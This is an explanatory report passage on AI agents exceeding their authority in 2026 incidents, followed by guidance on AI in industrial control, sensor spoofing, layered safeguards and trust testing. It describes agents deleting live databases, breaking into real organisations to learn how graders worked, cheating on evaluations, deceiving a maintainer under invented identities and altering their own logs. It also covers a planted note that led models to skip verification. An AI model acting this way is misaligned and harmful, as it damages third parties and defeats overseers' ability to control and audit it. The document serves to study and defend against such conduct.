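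A scoring rule can encourage such shortcuts without anyone intending it. Suppose a task is impossible, and the grader awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. An agent that stops and reports the problem scores 0. If a shortcut produces the correct answer with probability $p$, trying it scores $p$ on average, which always beats stopping. Now suppose reviewers catch a share $q$ of these attempts, award no point for them and deduct a penalty of $c$. The average score becomes

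$$(1-q)p-qc$$

If $p$ is 0.2 and $c$ is 1, the shortcut still scores better than stopping on average unless reviewers catch more than one attempt in six. The developer could instead award points for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. An award above 0.2 points would make stopping the better choice even if reviewers caught no shortcuts.

Training makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever earned points, and the habit can carry over to other work. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to one of its research models and found that attempts to cheat, such as searching for hidden files or evaluation code, became more frequent during the run. Training then reinforced the behaviour. The same model later led the largest incident of the year.

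### A deleted database

PocketOS sells software for running car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job for the company in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes. The agent deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds with a single command, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

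An AI coding agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume instead of stopping to ask a person, according to a report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). PocketOS and its customers then had a 30-hour outage.

Much of the public account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who had reason to spread the blame, but the missing controls are still easy to identify. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent used a root token, a key with very broad authority, and that the cloud provider Railway let the command that deleted the database erase the backups too. A token that worked only in staging would have prevented the deletion, and backups that the agent's token couldn't reach would have made recovery much easier.

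### A research question and a government website

In June, an OpenAI agent was trying to find out how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. It was meant to use public statistics. When the normal route failed, the agent found a vulnerability in Services Australia's Medicare statistics service and accessed internal files, but not individual patient records, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’*.

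Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on government documents tabled on 23 November. The agent gained access on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had noted the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, and emailed the agency on 10 September, after another 29 days. Officials saw the email the next day.

Besides the Medicare case, OpenAI's agents retrieved configuration details and survey totals from a Victorian health reporting system, and worked out hidden details of a database of bushfire history in New South Wales. As of an inquiry hearing on 6 October, the cases involved at least five Australian government sites, and OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

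### Break-ins during security tests

OpenAI uses the ExploitGym test to measure whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. In July, it ran the test with its usual safeguards switched off, in sandboxes meant to keep the agents off the internet. Agents began reaching the internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

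OpenAI let two researchers from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had meant these agents to work in isolation. The researchers had six days on site and left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, so the details are less certain than the main findings.

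Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers by cheating, but they concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that the grader would also check how they had found each answer. Wijk and colleagues find that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how answers were found, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

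Hugging Face itself discovered the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert about other activity by its agents on 19 July and linked those agents to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

The news prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. Each model had to find a piece of secret data in a fictional network, and its instructions stated that it had no internet access. The models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment.

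The three models behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What it did | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data, over four runs | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Considered the possibility, then decided it was in a simulation |
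| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

On 28 July, AISI discovered that agents in its own tests had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber range by seven models, with internet access deliberately enabled and the developers' cyber safeguards turned off. Agents took 19 such actions across ten of the runs, the first on 25 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

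In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm.

On 15 October, India's cyber agency, CERT-In, reported that AI agents under research and evaluation had accessed the live systems of several Indian organisations. The agents used credentials that the organisations had left exposed to read business records, including personal data. NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* reports that CERT-In named neither the AI companies nor the affected organisations, so some of these incidents may be ones that developers have also disclosed.

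### Comparing the cases

| Case | Production or test | What was meant to restrain the agent | Who found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Production | A separate staging environment, but its key also worked on live data | The victim | Within a day |
| Medicare | Training or test | A technical limit with a flaw in it | The developer | 54 days, and 30 more until the agency knew |
| Hugging Face | Test | A technical limit with flaws in it | The victim; the developer then traced it to its agents | At most 5 days for the victim, 9 for the developer |
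| Anthropic's three | Test | A written statement that there was no internet access | The developer | About three months for the earliest |
| AISI | Test | Almost nothing outside the sandbox: open internet and no written ban | The tester | 3 days |
| India | Test | Not published | The developers | Not published |

In every case with a published account, the agent met an obstacle and kept looking for a way around it. It also had access its task didn't require, through an overly powerful key, an unintended connection or a software flaw. Nobody was watching closely enough to stop the agent before it caused trouble.

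### Why victims rarely noticed

PocketOS lost its service and Hugging Face discovered an intruder, but the other victims mostly learned of the problem from the developer. Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems* (2026) reports that none of the Indian organisations detected the access, while Aryan's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) reports CERT-In as saying that most of them did not. Those that missed it would probably never have found out if the developers had kept quiet. In Australia, the October hearing was told that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

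An agent with a valid password looks like an authorised user. Rajesh Chhabra of the security company Acronis told Aryan that such access sets off no alarms. Indian organisations must report cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them, so the deadline never starts for a breach that nobody notices.

Developers had better evidence but still missed the incidents. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three by the next day. The evidence had been in its records for up to three months, but nobody had searched for it.

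Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's failures to notice and act on several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access. A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised system offline and cancelled the agents' credentials, but the leaders responsible for the response didn't see the significance of the agents' messages. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents regained internet access the next day.

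AISI did much better, containing the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But it discovered the incident only after three days of activity, through general security monitoring, because it had no system for watching the test as it ran.

A delay of nearly three months did limited harm at a statistics service. A water company would want to know about an intruder in its work-order system the same day, and it can't rely on a developer to report the intrusion. It can look for unusual activity on valid accounts, such as someone using a contractor's login to read ten years of records overnight. It can also search its own code and public files for exposed passwords, as CERT-In recommends.

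### Instructions and technical limits

An operator can restrain an agent with an instruction, such as "Do not cancel work orders", or with a technical limit, such as denying the agent's account permission to cancel them. The instruction only makes the model less likely to try, while ordinary software enforces the technical limit whatever the model outputs.

CERT-In advises developers to restrict internet access through the network, not through instructions to the model. Atul Arya, whose company Blackstraw helps businesses adopt AI, says in the Financial Express that "an instruction to the model is not a control". Anthropic's incidents partly support him. Its prompt described a limit that didn't exist, and this made the incidents worse because it led the models to treat real companies as part of an exercise.

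But instructions do matter. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed which systems they could attack. AISI hadn't told its agents to leave real people alone, because it wasn't clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons.

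Even a hundredfold reduction in how often agents exceed their authority may not be enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent oversteps in 1% of jobs and better instructions cut this to 0.01%. A fleet doing 1,000 jobs a day would still overstep about once every ten days. That might be acceptable if the worst result is a wrongly postponed inspection, but not if the agent can delete the maintenance database.

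Other content in an agent's context can also affect whether it follows its instructions. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised. One of them paused over this, and another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

Technical limits also failed. Hugging Face and the Medicare service had access controls, and OpenAI had a barrier between its agents and the internet, but the agents found flaws in all of them. An operator should therefore ask what happens if any one limit fails. At PocketOS, a second, independent limit on deleting backups would have made the first failure far less damaging. The scheduling agent should be instructed not to cancel orders, so that it rarely tries, and its account should lack permission to cancel them, so that an attempt does no harm.

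### What belongs to the test environment

Several causes in these cases would be rare at a water company. Testers had told the agents to attack something, switched off safeguards to measure the agents' full ability and, in some runs, set tasks with no legitimate solution. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, some with an unusually large reasoning budget. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier and says the automatic review in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Anthropic says its standard safeguards would have blocked the behaviour it found.

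Realistic tests also make it harder for a model to tell when a target is real. Test companies in a cyber range normally look genuine, so a model that finds a real company has little reason to treat it differently. AISI can't yet say when its agents recognised that they were acting in the real world, and describes the evidence as mixed.

Test conditions can't explain every incident, however. PocketOS used a released model for routine work. The Medicare agent was looking up health spending, a job an office might give an agent every day. In May, another OpenAI agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from files it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It tried to compromise an internal service to get them, but failed. An operator creates a similar situation when it gives an agent a job that depends on a missing file or an expired password.

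AISI misconfigured some prompts, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to go beyond its task. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had all the instructions they needed, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the behavior even in the tests.

### Ordinary failures or a need for stronger limits?

Many of these incidents look like familiar security failures. CERT-In traces its cases to exposed keys, forgotten interfaces and excessive permissions, all of which organisations already know how to fix. Anthropic's models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the open internet connection is hard to dispute. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure*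 (2026) emphasises OpenAI's missed warnings. A firmer response on 27 June would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

Others conclude that capable agents need stronger limits. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot.

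The strongest evidence for this view is that agents found previously unknown flaws, which quick patching can't prevent. OpenAI closed one route in early July, and within days the agents had found another. By pooling discoveries, they also achieved things no single agent could have. Some interfered with the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An operator relying on such an agent's own log would have trouble investigating it, which is another reason to keep separate records in the systems the agent uses.

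Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. His account offers some reassurance about the agent's motives, but an agent can take over a server without intending harm.

The explanations fit different cases. Known controls would almost certainly have prevented the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic's break-ins and much of what happened in India. They would also have reduced the damage at Hugging Face, but they protect less reliably against agents that keep finding new flaws. AISI's case fits both explanations, because the open internet connection was an ordinary weakness, but AISI had not previously seen an agent deceive a real maintainer unprompted.

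Better training may help too. Anthropic's newest model was the only one of the three that stopped, but by then it had already broken into a real company. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions, because the incidents involved different tests and that model had only one run.

On either view, an operator should fix the familiar weaknesses first. The disagreement matters more after that. If these were ordinary failures, good controls may be enough to let an agent work with little supervision. If capable agents can defeat good controls, the operator should also keep its most important systems entirely out of the agent's reach and review the arrangement each time the model changes.

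### Why these cases give no rate

The incidents show that agents can exceed their authority in several ways, but not how often they do. Calculating a rate requires counting both the incidents and the jobs in which one could have occurred, and both counts are missing for most uses of agents. For example, nobody knows how many coding jobs agents completed without trouble in the week PocketOS lost its database.

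The tests allow rates to be calculated, but the rates differ widely. Anthropic found that models overstepped in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found ten in 122, or about one in 12, which is almost 2,000 times the rate. Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, while AISI ran one hard challenge and deliberately left the internet open. Even on that single challenge, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. We can infer little from either test about an agent that schedules repairs with its safeguards on.

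It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face influenced one another, so their actions could count as one incident or 700.

Public cases are also a biased sample. A company that searches its records and publishes the results looks worse than one that doesn't search. Anthropic learned of its break-ins only because it searched, and the Medicare breach became public because OpenAI reported it. METR documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and wants developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst.

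An operator can collect better figures on its own agents. For each job, the water company could record the type of task, the model version and any request the permission check refused. If the scheduling agent tried to cancel work orders in 20 of its last 1,000 jobs, the company would have a useful warning, even though the check had blocked every attempt.

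## AI in systems that control physical processes

A wrong command to a chemical pump at a water company can make people ill, and restoring a backup won't undo the harm, whereas a wrong purchase order costs the company money and perhaps delays a repair. Operators of operational technology (OT) therefore put safety and continuity of service first. AI in a plant also has to work with old equipment that staff can rarely update.

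Some security measures that protect an office can cause harm in an industrial plant. Locking an account after three wrong passwords stops a thief from guessing, but it could also keep an engineer from closing a valve during a flood. Defensive software that disconnects a suspicious laptop interrupts one employee's work for an afternoon, but disconnecting a controller may stop water treatment. Godse writes in *Beyond the digital perimeter* that operational technology (OT) often has limited logging and can't run security software on its devices. After an accident, the company might not be able to tell whether an AI system, an intruder or a worn part moved the valve.

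Response time also limits where language models can be used for control. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes gas turbine controllers that typically run through their logic every few tens of milliseconds. The paper's language-model assistant takes a median of 4.8 seconds to answer a question, in which time a controller with a 40-millisecond cycle would run 120 times. This delay rules out such a model for fast control, but not for chemical dosing, where a plant may adjust the dose once an hour.

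### The joint guidance on AI in OT

The guidance CISA and its partner agencies published on 3 December 2025 has four principles. The last column of the table shows how each applies to the water company.

| Principle | What it involves | At the water company |
|---|---|---|
| Understand AI | Learning how AI fails in OT and training staff to check it | Teaching plant staff to test a dosing model's advice against a water sample |
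| Consider AI use in the OT domain | Asking whether an established tool would do, protecting plant data and questioning vendors | Comparing the model with the dosing formula already in use |
| Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks | Assigning responsibility, testing outside production and auditing | Naming the person who answers for the model |
| Embed oversight and failsafe practices | Monitoring the AI, involving people in decisions and planning for its failure | Returning to manual dosing when the model's errors pass a set limit |

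CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. The advice concerns physical safety, so it does not rule out using a language model to summarise maintenance records.

Their position on AI control in general is less strict. They advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before staff notice it, but they don't rule out such control. When AI updates control logic, they say operators should use safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to bring a person in.

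An AI system that logs into the plant network to fetch readings opens a path that an intruder could follow. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant sends the data out. For example, the water company's plant could copy its readings every hour over a one-way link to a server on the business network, where the AI would read them. Someone who hijacked the AI would then have no connection back to the controllers. The drawback is that a person has to enter each recommendation at the plant. The copied data also needs protection, since network diagrams and control logic would help an attacker plan.

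Some OT devices now arrive with AI built in. The agencies want operators' contracts to specify which AI features a product has, where its models run and how the vendor may use plant data. The operator should control when AI features are on, and should ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection. Vendors should also disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This requirement goes further than the usual disclosure of security flaws, because a model can give dangerous advice even when its software works as designed. A small utility may struggle to negotiate these terms alone.

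The guidance gives operators few numbers, so they have to decide for themselves how inaccurate a model may become before they switch it off. The agencies also acknowledge that current AI standards mostly suit IT and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires.

### Drift and false sensor data

Model drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs when conditions move away from those in the training data. A dosing model trained on three years of river data may do badly after ash from a wildfire washes into the river, even if the software has not changed. The company can detect drift by comparing predictions with later laboratory results. Retraining is difficult if staff have followed the model for a year, because the newest records mostly show doses recommended by the model.

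An accurate model can also fail because its data is wrong. A common safeguard is separate software that checks each action an agent proposes, but this software may rely on the same data as the agent. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested this problem on a simulated local power grid with 26 solar installations. The agent decides whether the installations may export more power. Exporting more power raises the voltage, which must stay below 105% of its nominal value.

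Suppose the voltage is 104.4% and a request would raise it by one percentage point, to an unsafe 105.4%. If an attacker falsifies data from the solar installations so that the grid's software estimates the voltage at 103.7%, the agent and the check both predict 104.7% and approve the request.

Xia's alternative takes readings from smart meters that the attacker doesn't control. It approves a request only if, at each chosen meter $j$,

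$$y_j+\Delta \hat{v}_j \le V_{\max}$$

where $y_j$ is the meter's reading, $\Delta \hat{v}_j$ is the predicted rise and $V_{\max}$ is the limit. In the example, the meter reads 104.4%, so the check refuses. The full version also tries part of the change first and compares the actual rise with the prediction.

| Check | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
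|---|---|---|
| Uses the agent's data | 95% | 3% |
| Uses the agent's data and stops 0.5 points below the limit | 71% | 51% |
| Uses the agent's data and stops 1 point below the limit | 22% | 100% |
| Asks the falsified source again | 94% | 3% |
| Uses four independent meters and a partial trial | 3% | 22% |

Getting better data helped much more than being stricter with bad data. Xia chose requests close to the limit, so the 22% false refusal rate would probably be lower in ordinary operation.

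How the check uses the meters also matters. When Xia fed the same four readings into the grid's overall voltage estimate, the false data largely outweighed them. The check also still relied on the falsified data for the installations' current output when it predicted the rise. Attackers who knew the design got 87% of unsafe requests approved by targeting that figure. When Xia instead based the prediction on the export limits that the grid company itself had set, the rate fell to 20%.

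Xia also put three Claude models in the agent's place and gave them access to the meters. They usually read the meters unprompted, and none of their decisions in 174 unsafe cases under attack pushed the voltage over the limit. But when a planted note said verification wasn't required, Claude Haiku 5.5 approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading the wrong meters. An enforced check outside the model blocked all three.

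Accidental errors in records were harder to catch. When the records placed a solar installation on the wrong one of the grid's three phases, the full check still approved 12% of unsafe requests. In a further test, the agents could choose whether to call the check, and they nearly always did. Making the check compulsory didn't reduce violations, because it had wrongly approved almost all of the actions that caused them.

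### False alarms, explanations and lost skills

When faults are rare, most of a model's alarms can be false even if it seldom flags a healthy machine. Suppose a model examines 500 machines a day and one in 1,000 examinations involves a fault. If it detects 90% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of healthy machines, staff will get about five false alarms a day and about one real alarm every two days. After a month of this, they may stop checking the alarms. CISA and its partners therefore tell operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives.

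Staff could sort the alarms more easily if they knew why the model raised each one. A language model will give a reason when asked, but the reason may be wrong. Fu and Gabriel partly avoid this problem by showing engineers the section of control logic behind an answer, since the model can't alter that logic. Al-Refai and colleagues find that most papers on power-grid agents don't test whether explanations improve people's decisions.

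People also need enough practice to run the process without the AI. A presentation published by the Korea Green Growth Trust Fund (2025) describes how staff at South Korean water plants dose chemicals by hand. They test the water in a laboratory, consult a reference table and use their own judgement, and they need more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change. That delay is a reason to automate dosing, but staff would have to return to the manual method if the automation failed.

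### A wrong chlorine dose, step by step

Suppose an AI adviser at the water company's treatment plant recommends a chlorine dose every hour. The usual dose is 2 milligrams per litre (all figures in this example are invented). A film builds up on a sensor, which then reports too little chlorine in the treated water, and the adviser recommends 6 milligrams per litre.

The duty engineer sees the recommendation first. Tripling the dose should look odd if the river hasn't changed, and testing the water by hand would expose the faulty sensor. But an engineer who is dealing with another alarm and has had months of good advice may accept the recommendation anyway. The engineer could try the dose in a simulator, such as the one in *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026), which forecasts 1,000 time steps in about 1.2 seconds. If the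 simulator uses data from the same sensor, though, its forecast may make the wrong dose look right.

Next, the controller applies fixed limits. It accepts only doses between 1 and 3 milligrams and changes the dose by at most 0.1 milligrams every ten minutes. The dose therefore takes 100 minutes to reach 3 milligrams and stops there, which gives staff time to notice. *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement, in which the controller has final control over settings, limits how fast they change and holds each one for a minimum time.

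The last protection is an independent safety system with its own chlorine sensor and logic. If the water leaving the plant contains more than 4 milligrams of chlorine per liter or less than 0.5, the system stops the dosing pump and closes the outlet, and customers draw on stored water for a few hours. If the system only stopped the pump, the plant would send out untreated water. The lower threshold covers mistakes that the controller's limits allow, such as a dose of 1 milligram per liter when the river water is dirty and needs 2.

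Suppose the AI can also change the controller's limits and raises them whenever they would block its recommendation. The table is based on assumed rates: the AI makes 20 seriously wrong recommendations a year, the engineer misses one in ten of them, and the limits and the safety system each fail one time in 100, independently of everything else.

| What the AI can change | Protections that still work | Expected serious overdoses |
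|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Engineer, limits, safety system | One in 5,000 years |
| The controller's limits | Engineer, safety system | One in 50 years |
| The limits and the safety system's thresholds | Engineer | Two a year |

The second row is optimistic if the protections share equipment. If the safety system read the same dirty sensor as the adviser, it would miss every one of these overdoses, and giving the AI control of the limits would be enough to cause two a year. The engineer's screen is also a weak point. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test in which Booz Allen, a consulting firm, had AI models attack a mock factory. A local setting blocked a remote motor start on one run, but a model found a way to falsify the control-room displays.

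The company will sometimes have good reason to change the limits, for instance when storm water needs more than 3 milligrams. A senior engineer can do this from a separate account after a colleague agrees, but the AI's account cannot change the limits. This works only if the engineers calculate the new limits themselves, because if they copy the AI's suggestions, the AI in effect controls the limits.

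### Language models in plants and simulations

Power plants already use language models for advice. GE Vernova, which employs Fu and Gabriel, has installed their assistant at two gas-fired plants. After an emergency shutdown, an engineer has to trace backwards through the control logic to find what could have caused it, which can take hours. At one plant, that logic contains about 97,000 blocks and 121,000 signals.

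The assistant sorts the engineer's question into one of eight types, using the language model only when simple rules can't classify it. Ordinary software searches a map of the control logic, and the model explains the result. The assistant runs on a server inside the plant and can read alarms and past readings but can't send commands. An engineer still has to check those readings to find out which of the possible causes occurred.

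An earlier version let the language model plan the search itself. It was slower, its searches returned different results for the same question, and it sometimes answered without searching. The earlier version scored 85% for correctness on 40 test questions and the new version scored 94%, though another language model graded the answers. Fu and Gabriel haven't measured whether the assistant shortens outages.

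Agents that propose actions on the power grid have mostly been used in simulations. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) tested one in a simulated control room for a transmission grid. Software outside the model blocked any action with side effects until a person approved it, and the block held in all 1,416 runs with four models. Without that software, the main model acted without approval in all 45 runs that required it.

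Al-Refai and colleagues find that tests of grid agents rarely cover corrupted data, outdated maps of the network or cascading failures. One dispatch assistant could give correct advice too late or without enough urgency in rare events. The researchers want future agents to have separate privileges for advising, supervising and acting.

Research on AI in buildings is similarly cautious. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of research on heating and ventilation, found no language model that issued safety-related commands without human oversight. A model that did so would need a fixed fallback controller and an independent sensor watchdog, and the review found no prototype with either. Vendors may soon be less cautious. In October 2026, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE announced that they would develop industrial agents that recommend or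 initiate corrections, according to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*.

### Narrower models that already control plants

Other kinds of AI already control physical equipment directly. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several agents from the automation company Yokogawa run the process that removes acid gases from natural gas. They use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions score best. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator, then introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still applied.

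South Korea has gone furthest in using AI to control water treatment. K-water, the state water company, finished a pilot at its Hwaseong plant in April 2022, according to its *AI Water Treatment Plant*. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) reported after a visit that AI there controls inlet valves, chemical dosing and filtration. A summary from the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describes human involvement in setting the chemical rates as "minimal". K-water planned to extend the system to 43 plants by the end of 2024, and K-water (2025) still lists gradually expanding unmanned operation among its aims.

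Daejeon's city waterworks announced that AI-based dosing of coagulant, a chemical that makes dirt clump together, would be fully operational at one plant from May 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. KICT, a Korean research institute, has demonstrated a more cautious design in which seven models predict the dose every hour and a simulated plant checks each prediction before the real plant uses it, as the newspaper's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* describes. KICT plans further trials with other kinds of raw water, which would help show how well the models perform in unfamiliar conditions.

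| Field use | Kind of AI | Authority | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova, two gas-fired power plants | Language model with fixed search software | Advises only | No measured effect on outages |
| Fadhili gas plant | Reinforcement learning | Controls the process | 10–15% less solvent and steam, about 5% less power |
| KICT demonstration | Seven predictive models | Sets the dose after a simulated check | Lower chemical use |

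The Fadhili figures reported by Cook (2025) come from the companies involved, which announced the system while the plant was still evaluating it. Savings of this size are plausible and valuable. However, the figures don't include how often staff had to override the AI or how often the safety functions activated, and an operator would need to know both to judge the risk.

A good safety record also takes a long time to build. If a system runs for $n$ years without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ a year, at 95% confidence. Two trouble-free years at one plant are therefore compatible with a rate of 1.5 serious failures a year. A plant would need 150 trouble-free years to show that such failures happen less than once in 50 years. The 43 plants in K-water's plan could together accumulate 150 years of operation in three and a half years, if they all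 ran the same system under similar conditions and reported every failure.

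## How organisations test whether an agent can be trusted

Trusting an AI agent means having a justified expectation that it will do a particular task acceptably, with particular permissions, in a particular environment. The expectation is justified if the evidence for it would persuade a sceptic. A water company may have good grounds to trust its scheduling agent to book routine pump inspections. Those grounds give it little reason to trust the same agent to buy parts, because booking inspections doesn't test how the agent handles a false price from a supplier.

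Al-Refai and colleagues likewise argue that trustworthiness isn't a fixed property of a model. They cite ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard, under which engineers define the conditions a system can handle, detect when it has left them, and switch to a safe fallback. For the scheduling agent, those conditions might cover routine repairs while the stock database is online. A flood that damages twelve stations at once would fall outside them, and the agent should then hand the work to a planner.

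A change in any part of the definition reopens the question:

| What changes | Example | Evidence that no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The vendor moves it to a newer model | Results of all earlier behaviour tests |
| Task | It starts planning emergency repairs | Its record on routine inspections |
| Permissions | It can place orders as well as draft them | Any finding that its mistakes were harmless |
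| Environment | Suppliers' agents begin writing to it | Tests in which only staff wrote to it |

If the vendor changes the model, the company can reuse its test scenarios but not the old results. A short repeat of the earlier tests will probably be enough if the company only adds a storeroom to the stock database.

### Threat models and tests

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, what they would want and how they could get it. Dehghantanha distinguishes five kinds of adversary: an outsider who uses the agent directly, someone who controls content it reads, a supplier of its components, an insider, and an attacker who has taken over a service it relies on. An operator should add the agent itself to this list, since agents have overstepped their authority even when no attacker was involved.

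A threat model shows which tests are missing. If the water company lists suppliers' emails as a route of attack but has only tested the agent on staff requests, it knows to test the agent on those emails next. A threat model can't show how likely an attack is or that its list of threats is complete. For example, before July 2026, few companies would have listed an agent breaking into another firm to find out how a test is graded.

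Capability tests measure what a model can do when it tries, and behaviour tests measure what it does when someone attacks or tempts it. AISI's Zero Energy range, a capability test, shows that GPT-6 Astra can take over a particular hardened network, but not whether it would do so unasked. Help Net Security adds that AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and that the range had no cloud identity provider, although most organisations rely on one.

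Capability scores can be too low or too high. AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changes measured capability, so a failure under a tight limit is weak evidence that a model can't do the task. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, common methods were searching for solutions online and attacking systems outside the test, including the one that hosted the model. A model that finds the answer online gets credit for a skill it may not have, unless testers read the record of what it did.

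OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports behaviour tests that compare Astra with its predecessor. OpenAI ran these tests without the outer safeguards that its products use.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Looks for a way round an access warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a planted, off-limits service during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
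| Causes an unintended outcome in workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The workplace tasks had ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, but each could be completed safely. Telling the model when to ask for approval more than halved Sol's rate but barely changed Astra's. An operator that measured the benefit of such instructions on Sol would therefore overestimate their benefit after upgrading to Astra.

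Tests like these can show that one model behaves better than another in the situations tested, but not that it will behave well elsewhere. OpenAI warns that finding no failures in these tests doesn't establish that Astra will respect every restriction in other settings.

### Red teams, trials, records and auditors

Red teaming can prove that a weakness exists. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, attacked ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. The team found two previously unknown vulnerabilities but at first thought attackers couldn't use them. It then combined them with a hijacking attack on the agent. This worked about half the time and, in certain circumstances, could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites.

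If the team had stopped at its first judgement, its report would have been falsely reassuring. A red team that finds no flaws may have lacked the skill, time or access to find them, so a buyer should ask about all three.

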